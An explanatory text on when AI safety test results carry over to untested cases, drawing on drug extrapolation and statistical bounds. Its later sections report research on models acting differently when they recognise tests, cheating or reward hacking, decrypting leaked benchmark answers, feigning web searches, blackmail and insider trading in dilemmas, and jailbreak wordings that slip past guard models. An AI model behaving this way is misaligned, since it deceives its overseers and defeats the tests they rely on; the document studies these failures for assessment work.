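Every argument of this kind needs evidence that the target is similar enough, and it is not obvious where that evidence can come from. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To justify applying the results of a drug trial in adults to children, a researcher has to know that the drug works the same way in children. But a researcher who already knew how it worked in children would not need the adult trial.

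Steel replies that the researcher can learn enough about the target without learning everything. The researcher works out the mechanism step by step in the reference population, and then compares only the steps at which the two populations are likely to differ. Comparing a late step is often enough, if any earlier difference that matters would have to show up there.

One of his cases is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Both animals convert it into a compound that damages DNA, but mice have an enzyme that neutralises this compound very efficiently. Researchers can study that step in human liver cells to decide which animal is the better guide to humans, and so learn something about the risk to people without giving anyone aflatoxin. In human cells, the step is more like the rat's.

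This breaks the circle only if the researcher knows where differences are likely. The developers of TGN1412 sensibly compared the receptor and how strongly the antibody bound to it, but the important difference was in which cells carried the receptor. As with chemical read-across, comparing known steps is better at showing that a harm will carry over than at showing that none will occur.

Other critics doubt that people understand mechanisms well enough. In a 2013 paper, Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argued that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and that mechanisms can behave in unexpected ways. Drugs for irregular heartbeats are a well-known example. Irregular beats after a heart attack predicted death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but a large trial found that more of the treated patients died.

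In 2019 the philosopher Donal Khosrowi raised a further objection, about the size of effects. A few comparisons between rats and people can show that aflatoxin can cause cancer in people, but predicting how many cancers a given dose will cause may require so much information about people that the rat studies add little. Steel's method is most convincing for claims about whether a cause has an effect and in which direction. It is less convincing for numerical claims, such as an assessor's claim that fewer than 0.5% of an AI's answers are harmful.

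### Drawing where two populations differ

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when a numerical result can be carried over from one population to another. In their method, the researcher draws a diagram of the causes and marks every place where the populations may differ. The researcher can then determine mathematically whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the target population, and if so, how.

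A small diagram for a drug could have three boxes, with one arrow from the dose to the blood level and another from the blood level to the harm. A fourth box, S, stands for any difference between adults and children. Its only arrow runs to the blood level, because children may clear the drug more slowly. No arrow runs from S to the harm, which means that a given blood level is equally dangerous for both groups.

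For this diagram, the risk in children is

P\*(harm | do(dose)) = Σ P(harm | do(dose), level) × P\*(level | do(dose))

The asterisk marks quantities for children, and "do" means that researchers give the dose instead of observing who happens to take it. The sum runs over the possible blood levels. Researchers therefore need the risk at each blood level, which they take from adult data, and the share of children who reach each level, which they can measure in a small study.

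Suppose the harm affects 0.5% of adults with a normal blood level and 5% of those with a high one. If 10% of adults reach the high level, the overall risk for adults is 0.95%. If 30% of children reach it, the risk for children is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 5%, or 1.85%. Exposure matching relies on this reasoning. A result can carry over from one population to another if someone can measure and correct for the differences between them.

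The formula is valid if adults and children with the same dose and blood level face the same risk. This can fail if children's developing organs are more sensitive at the same blood level, which would add an arrow from S to the harm. It can also fail if something unmeasured affects both the blood level and the harm. For example, if adults mostly reach high levels because of kidney disease, which also makes the harm more likely, then adults with high levels are a poor guide to children whose levels are high only because their enzymes are immature.

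Anyone who leaves out an arrow from S is claiming that the populations do not differ at that point. The mathematics cannot be used to check this claim, which has to come from outside the diagram. A diagram for TGN1412 drawn in 2005 might well have had no arrow from S to the step after binding, and it would then have allowed the extrapolation. The method therefore doesn't remove the extrapolator's circle, but it does show which facts about the target someone has to establish.

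### What an LLM assessor has in place of pharmacology

The medication assistant from the invented example passed tests on 12 drug classes, and an assessor might want to extend the verdict to a thirteenth. The assessor could make three comparisons like those in E11A: whether questions about the new class pose the same kind of problem, whether the model processes them in the same way, and whether it answers them equally well. A pharmacist can make the first comparison, and testing a sample of questions can support the third. For the second, medicine can draw on pharmacology, but the assessor has much less to rely on.

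One substitute is knowledge of how the model was trained. If the developer trained it to handle dosing questions carefully and included drugs of the thirteenth class, we have some reason to expect the same behaviour there. But outsiders rarely know what the training contained, and nobody can reliably work out from it what a model will do. Another substitute is measurements inside the model, which come closest to a blood level because they reflect a step between the question and the answer. But probes often lose much of their accuracy on new kinds of request, whereas for many drugs the relation between blood level and effect is known and also holds in new groups of patients.

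The assessor also has no equivalent of the biology that all people share. Children and adults have the same organs and nearly all the same enzymes, so a pharmacologist can start with a short list of likely differences, such as body weight and the maturity of the liver and kidneys. The assessor has no such list for prompts, and so does not know which boxes to draw in Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams or which of them S should point to.

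Developers can partly make up for this by building in a step they understand. Suppose the assistant has to take every dose from a database that pharmacists have checked, and a simple program blocks any reply whose dose differs from the entry. Doses for the thirteenth class then pass through the same step as the others, and the assessor can inspect that step directly, much as Steel compares a late stage of a mechanism. This supports a claim about wrong doses, but it does not cover a reply that gives the correct dose to someone who should not take the drug.

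An LLM assessor can run far more tests than a drug company can. Testing a drug on 4,000 children instead of 40 would be expensive and might harm some of them, but putting 4,000 questions to an assistant before release costs little and harms nobody. If all the answers were safe, the zero-failure bound would be below 0.1% without borrowing evidence from other classes of question. When an assessor can write realistic questions for a new class, testing the assistant on them is therefore usually better than arguing that the class resembles those already tested.

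## Estimating the risk of an untested case

An assessor can't always test new cases before making a decision, because what users will ask may still be unknown. The assessor must then estimate the risk from tested cases, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. For example, the same 600 safe answers about twelve drug classes can give an upper bound of 0.5% or 22% on the risk for a thirteenth class.

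### Twelve classes or 600 questions

The lower figure is the zero-failure bound for 600 independent draws, and it covers only new questions about the 12 tested classes. What the testers know about new classes comes from how those 12 turned out, so here they should count classes. If the thirteenth class comes from the same source as the others, and none of the 12 fails, the 95% upper bound on the chance that it fails is

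1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

The unit of replication is the thing that researchers draw independently. Counting several measurements of one unit as separate units is pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, also warns that standard corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, significance tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time give one 8 to 12% of the time.

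The 22% bound also depends on the testers noticing any class that fails. Suppose a class fails if 5% of the answers about it are harmful. With 50 questions, the testers would miss such a class with probability 0.95^50, or 7.7%. Allowing for this raises the bound from 22% to 24%. The testers could have done better by spreading their 600 questions over 60 classes, ten in each. They would then miss a failing class 60% of the time, but the bound would fall to 12%, because the number of classes matters more than how thoroughly they test each one.

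If the assessor wants the average rate of harmful answers in new classes, the bound depends on how much the answers within a class resemble one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction, which turns n questions into a smaller effective number:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per class. The intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of all the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between classes, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For the medication test, m is 50:

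| Intra-class correlation | Effective number of questions | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 403 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 102 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

The bounds in the middle rows are approximate because the correction was designed for variances. A more serious problem is that the assessor can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, since all its verdicts are the same. The assessor has to take ρ from another test, such as a test of an earlier version that sometimes failed, or assume the worst case of 1.

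A value of ρ from another test may not fit either, because the effective number of independent measurements depends on which quantity the assessor is estimating. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 grouped measurements that was equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A correlation measured on the general quality of answers could therefore be wrong for rare harmful answers.

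None of these figures applies if the testers chose the 12 classes because they were common or easy to write questions about. A class they left out because its dosing rules are complicated does not come from the same population as the tested ones, and its risk could be well above 22%.

### A limit on how fast risk can change

Counting classes ignores how close the new case is to the tested ones. To use that information, the assessor needs the limit L on how fast risk changes with distance, as in the example of the 125 mg dose. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz condition. If a tested case has risk p(t) and the highest acceptable risk is c, the verdict extends to every case within the distance

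d = (c − p(t)) / L

Suppose the tested risk is 1%, the highest acceptable risk is 5%, and the risk changes by at most L = 0.4 (40 percentage points) per unit of distance. The verdict then extends to a distance of 0.04 / 0.4, or 0.1. But if testers find two prompts 0.02 apart, and the model never fails on one and always fails on the other, L must be at least 1 / 0.02, or 50. The verdict then extends to a distance of at most 0.04 / 50, or 0.0008. For text, there may be no other prompt that close.

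Testing can only show that L is at least a certain size, because each new pair of cases either leaves the steepest known slope unchanged or raises it. The assessor needs an upper limit on L. A single pair can disprove a proposed limit, but testing more pairs can't establish one, so the limit has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

Measured slopes for LLMs are steep. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% for the original to 45% for the worst rewording. If an embedding placed these two prompts 0.1 apart, L would be at least 4.5 and the verdict in the example would hold only within a distance of 0.009.

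The model's sampling settings also matter. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a Lipschitz condition to bound how much a model's unsafe rate can change when further training changes its weights. It notes that the rate changes smoothly when the model samples its answers, although the Lipschitz constant, L, may be large. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the weights can make the model's output jump. The paper does not estimate L and describes the result as "not a safety certificate".

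The assessor could more easily support a weaker claim by drawing 300 random pairs of prompts that lie within 0.1 of each other and measuring the risk of both prompts in each pair. If the two risks differ by no more than four percentage points in every sampled pair, the zero-failure bound implies that they differ by more than that in at most 1% of all such pairs. This is useful evidence about neighbouring prompts in general, but the risks could still differ by any amount in up to one pair in a hundred.

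### Measuring the tested cases efficiently

The distance formula also requires p(t), which takes many answers per prompt to measure. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, reduce the number by deciding after each answer which prompt to try next. They keep a probability distribution over each prompt's failure probability and update it with every result. Starting from a uniform prior, for example, r failures in n tries give an estimate of

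(r + 1) / (n + 2)

The assessor sets a threshold, such as a 95% chance of a good answer, and estimates how many prompts meet it. The next try goes to the prompt whose result should most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. For example, a prompt that has failed once in 15 tries needs more testing, but one that has failed all ten tries does not.

GAIA is a set of questions that an AI agent answers by searching the web. In a single run, the agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly, but repeated runs indicated that it had more than a 90% chance of answering correctly on only about six of the 27. On GAIA and another agent benchmark, choosing prompts adaptively took 43 to 44% fewer tries than trying each one equally often.

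On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method saved 54 to 84% at thresholds of 80% or lower, but nothing at a threshold of 95%. The model refused nearly every request on almost every try, and it took many tries to confirm that such a request met the 95% threshold. This is a drawback for safety testing, where most prompts pass and the thresholds have to be strict.

Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as independent, so the results for one prompt don't affect the estimate for another. Even after 600 prompts with no failures, the estimate for an untested prompt would still be the one the assessor started with, which is 50% under a uniform prior. To use results from some prompts to estimate the risk of another, the assessor has to add an assumption that links them.

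Kher and colleagues mention, but do not use, a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby prompts tend to have similar risks. The assessor can use the tested prompts to estimate how strongly nearby risks are linked, which makes the model a form of borrowing. It needs no strict limit on how steeply risk changes between prompts, but its estimates would be badly wrong around an isolated jump like the one in the previous example.

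### When the mix of cases changes

Sometimes every kind of case has been tested, but users ask about some kinds more often than the testers did. The assessor can then correct the average by reweighting it. If group g makes up a share w of the cases in use and fails at rate r, the overall rate is

R = Σ w_g × r_g

Suppose the medication assistant gives harmful answers to 0.1% of questions about one medicine and 4% of questions about combinations. If 90% of questions are about one medicine and 10% are about combinations, the overall rate is 0.49%. If the split is even, the rate is 2.05%, more than four times as high, although the assistant has not changed.

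Reweighting assumes that the rate within each group stays the same. If the testers asked about pairs of medicines and real users ask about five at once, the 4% may be far too low. The assessor can split the groups more finely, but each group then contains fewer tests. A group with ten tests, all answered safely, has an upper bound of 26%, so if it accounts for half of all use, it could contribute 13 percentage points to the overall rate.

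An untested group has no measured rate to multiply by its share of users. If 5% of users ask about herbal remedies, which the testers left out, and the rest ask in the original 90:10 mix, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.47% to 5.47%. Even if the 5% figure is exact, only tests of that group, or an argument that it behaves like another group, can narrow this range.

A developer with an earlier product can avoid much of the reweighting by testing on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated judge then measures how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. After release, the researchers apply the same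 judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

They did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and several models in the GPT-5 series. Predicted and actual rates agreed well over a wide range, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method is to predict that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, their method was more accurate than this for only 11 of the 20 kinds, although it did better when rates had changed by at least half.

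The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

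The accuracy of the predictions still depended on the mix of conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Old conversations also can't show what happens when a new model's added abilities lead people to use it in new ways. Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

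### Guarantees for new cases from the same source

Some statistical methods, such as the PAC-Bayes family (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), come with a proof that they will hold for new cases. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies PAC-Bayes to automated judges, so it bears on whether the verdicts themselves are right.

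Developers often train a judge on labelled examples and have few left over for testing it. The zero-failure bound would be too optimistic on the training examples, because the judge may have learned their labels by heart. PAC-Bayes allows the same examples to serve both purposes, at the price of a penalty for how much the judge could have memorised. Lamb and colleagues measure this by the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. For a judge that makes no mistakes on n examples, their bound simplifies to

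error rate ≤ 1 − e^(−C/n), where C = K + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05)

K is roughly 0.7 times the number of bits. In the most compact example, the change that training made to an eight-billion-parameter judge takes only 80 bits to describe, so K is about 63. If the judge made no mistakes on 792 training examples, the bound would be about 8%, compared with a zero-failure bound of 0.4% for 792 fresh examples. Reusing the training data therefore gives a much looser bound when there is little of it.

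With about 300,000 examples, the penalty for such a small change nearly disappears, and the bound depends mostly on the judge's actual mistakes. On a dataset of that size, Lamb and colleagues could guarantee that their compact judges would be wrong on no more than 17 to 23% of new cases, depending on the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning changed so much that describing the changes took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The upper bound on the error rate was then 100%, which made the guarantee worthless.

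Even a much lower error rate might not show that a judge is reliable if the assistant rarely fails. If 0.5% of the assistant's answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer safe is wrong only 0.5% of the time. The assessor would need a separate guarantee about the judge's error rate on harmful answers.

The guarantee also covers only new cases that arise in the same way as the examples. Lamb and colleagues require the tested model, its settings, its system prompt and the distribution of users' prompts to stay fixed. A company that certified a judge on answers about 12 drug classes would lose the guarantee if users started asking about a thirteenth or if the company updated the assistant.

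Conformal methods, another family, rely on ranking. Suppose testers take 99 random prompts and sample answers to each until one is unsafe. They count the answers each prompt took, and the fifth-smallest count is 40. A new prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five quickest to fail, so the chance that its first 39 answers are all safe is at least 95%.

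Many prompts produce no unsafe answer before the testers run out of money. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) handles this with survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The paper's method also includes a rule for dividing the available samples among the prompts.

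This conformal guarantee holds on average over new prompts. The prompts that fail early could all belong to one drug class, and users who ask about that class would have much less protection than the 95% average. The ranking argument also fails for a new class, because a prompt from a different source is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, which violates the independence assumption behind PAC bounds. An assessor could instead count each complete run as one case, but 50 runs of 200 steps would then provide 50 cases rather than 10,000.

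### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An assistant that will answer millions of questions may fail on some that are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a method developed at Anthropic to predict such failures from tests that contain none. They measure each prompt's failure probability, which can be informative even when it is tiny, instead of recording only whether the prompt passed or failed. They base their predictions on how the highest probability grows as they test more prompts.

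The method has four steps:

1. Measure the failure probability p of each tested prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher on the other.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one prompt in a million.

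Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data. On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by a third:

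| Share of prompts | Failure probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In multiple-choice tests of behaviour such as seeking power, the method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

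Most forecasts about dangerous substances concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but only roughly approximates the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The method predicted correctly 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

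Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure failure probabilities. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and then correct for the difference between the two versions. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular failing answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the model with an unsafe version in different proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, then extend a straight-line trend back to the original model. This took up to 30 times fewer samples on the small model Qwen 3 4B, but they found the trend by observation and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

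These shortcuts can make the estimated risk too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for failing inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate, and it performed best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. Someone assessing a possible catastrophe may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

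A precise estimate can also describe prompts that nobody would write. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using as few as 200 tests. They split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten draws a long answer, one in ten of those draws a very long one, and one in ten of those draws an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1%. A random procedure picked the tokens in each prompt with the help of a second model, and changing the second model changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

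### More of the same kind

The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they did not test what happens when this assumption is false. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting the temperature further down. The comparison is apt because many lakes have a layer in summer where the temperature falls abruptly, and measurements above that layer would not reveal it.

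The "unseen" prompts in a successful forecast may closely resemble the tested ones. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the highest risk among new prompts. They had 309 requests in 25 wordings each, and they split the wordings at random, using 30% for testing and the rest for prediction. The chance that a given request had no wording in the tested part was 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests. Testing whether it works for new requests would have required keeping all 25 wordings of each request on the same side of the split.

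Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify three sources of error in Anthropic's method. The first is chance, and the second is that the true trend curves away from the straight line. The third arises when use includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test happened to miss, which always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, about 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one.

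The same error occurred with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

A better forecasting method may not solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict how it will behave on the rare ones. They propose instead training the model until its worst failures follow the trend in its milder ones. This training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze and about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret.

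Such training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version without one, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of input included in the training, so a developer would have to know about a rare kind of input before training could make its risk predictable.

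## Recognising when similarity is no evidence of safety

Every way of estimating an untested risk assumes that the tested cases were fair samples of the system's behaviour. They are not fair samples if the developer trained the model on them, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Even fair samples reveal little about which failures a user will find by searching for them, or about a task with a different history or different tools. In all these situations, an untested case can closely match a tested one even though one is safe and the other is not.

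### When the developer trained on the tests

Suppose the 600 medication test questions, with good answers, had ended up in the training data for the assistant's next version. That version might answer all 600 safely because it had learned those answers, and still give a harmful answer to a slightly different question. The zero-failure bound would no longer hold, because the questions would not be a fresh sample.

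A model trained on the tests can score higher on public prompts than on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) measured this gap for guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests for harm. The study tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

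The two sets differ in more than age. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through does much better on the public set. Young's totals are detailed enough to work out the results for harmful prompts alone. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts:

| Guard model | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful only: public | Harmful only: new |
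|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90 to 91% | 29 to 36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84 to 85% | 37 to 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82 to 83% | 43 to 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21 to 22% | 19 to 27% |

The three guards that did best on public prompts did much worse on new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so Young's statement that all the models degraded substantially is too strong.

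Young acknowledges that the study can't prove the guards saw the public prompts in training. The new prompts put requests in plausible professional settings, and may favour styles that Young expected to succeed. In one example, the user asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), as plenty of honest users might. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be defensible.

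A published prompt can also make a model look worse than other versions of it would. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a scenario, public since November 2023, that tempts a model into insider trading. The researchers wrote 200 variants of different lengths and ran each 100 times. Qwen 3 engaged in insider trading in about 31% of runs on the published prompt and at similar rates on variants of similar length, but almost never on much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 did so in over 85% of runs on the published prompt and hardly ever on much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

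The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 saw the prompt in training. But Claude Haiku 3, which should not have had access to it, also did worse on versions close to the published one, so length or framing may be the cause. A much shorter version may also leave out some of the pressure to commit the violation. Whatever the cause, the result on this one prompt poorly predicted results on other prompts making the same request.

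Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, have more direct evidence, because they controlled the training themselves. Their tests at Anthropic place a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then gave it different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
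|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with acceptable actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on this test, but not in a separate automated audit that looks for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on giving advice did best of the models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

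Other training that did not resemble the test also improved behaviour on it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The quality of the answers also mattered, since misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution.

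These experiments used one developer's smaller models and the developer's own audit, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they did not test. Still, the comparison shows that an assessor can usefully ask how far a test was from the training data. A good result far from that data is much better evidence about other untested cases than a good result close to it. Models that do well close to the training data can also still differ from one another. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on documents they had trained on earlier.

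The best remedy is a fresh test that is written after the training data are fixed and is kept private. But the test becomes less reliable as a developer tries more versions of the assistant on it. Suppose a developer tries ten versions, each of which gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time. Each has a 4.9% chance of answering all 600 fresh questions safely, so if their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. The developer could then release that version with no recorded failures, although it is no safer than the others.

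Answers can also leak during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to web-search tests appear in papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model taking the test can find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### When the model can tell a test from real use

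A model can still recognise newly written test questions as tests. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of the cases it treats as tests and on 2% of the others, and it treats 90% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests. It will fail 0.29% of the time in testing and 1.81% of the time in use, more than six times as often. The test and real requests may match in subject, wording and difficulty but differ in details that reveal the test, such as invented company names or a convenient opportunity to misbehave. A similarity measure based on the request ignores these details.

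Current models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how often Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in an automated audit. An investigator with access to the model's internal state reviewed transcripts, and in 43% of them a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

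Some smaller experiments did measure the change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a chance to cheat and added one line to tell it that the environment was part of a benchmark. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports the results of telling the model in the prompt that safety researchers would review its answer. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov quotes a description of an Anthropic experiment that changed the model's internal state instead of the prompt.

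| What the researchers changed | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Added a line calling the task a benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| Added the same line | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Announced a review by safety researchers | Claude Opus 4.7 | Refusals of harmful requests fell by 34 points |
| Announced the same review | Qwen3-235B | Refusals rose by 22 points |
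| Weakened the internal signal of being tested | A Claude model | Misaligned behaviour rose moderately |

An assessor cannot correct for test awareness with a standard adjustment, because the same announcement changed two models' behaviour in opposite directions. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either, because neither model mentioned the evaluation on the prompts used for that comparison.

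The Fable 5.2 result comes from about two days of work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Another observation in the same post suggests the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a set of tasks designed to tempt it, compared with about 30% for the next best model. This good behaviour did not extend to an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, on which Fable 5.2 did cheat.

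Adding more variants of a test does not help if the model can recognise them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's reason for not reporting full results of one suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. The suite had many variants of three scenarios, and in all three the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore expected it to recognise all the variants as tests, even when it did not say so. Hundreds of such variants may add little to what the first three scenarios revealed.

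To check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, an assessor can keep the request fixed and vary only the cues that suggest one. If the failure rate changes, the test result can't be applied to real use without further evidence. Cases drawn from real use, like the recent conversations that OpenAI replays with a new model, remove many of these cues, but they include few extreme situations, such as ones in which the model could blackmail somebody.

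Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then went ahead with it. It often justified its misbehaviour by saying that no real person would be hurt. Such a test might overstate the risk in real use, or it might show what the model will do when it mistakes real customers for simulated ones.

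### When someone is looking for a failure

As the harmful answer at 125 mg showed, the average failure rate can be low even when one neighbour always fails. Suppose a question has 10,000 possible wordings, and the assistant always fails on one and never on the rest. A test of every wording would measure an average failure rate of 0.01%. But an attacker who tries the wordings in turn will find the bad one, and can then reuse it or publish it. If copies of it come to make up 1% of all requests, the assistant's overall failure rate will be about 1%, a hundred times the rate measured in the test.

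The bad wording doesn't have to work every time. The worst rewording in Angell and colleagues' study worked 45% of the time, and a wording with that success rate would have an 83% chance of working at least once in three tries.

Attackers can also choose the category in which a system is weakest. In Young's study, the ten guards together misjudged between 8.9% and 27.8% of the prompts in each category of one public benchmark, but 96.8% of the new requests framed as corporate business. There were only 28 of these requests, and Young wrote them to get past the guards, but a real attacker would do the same.

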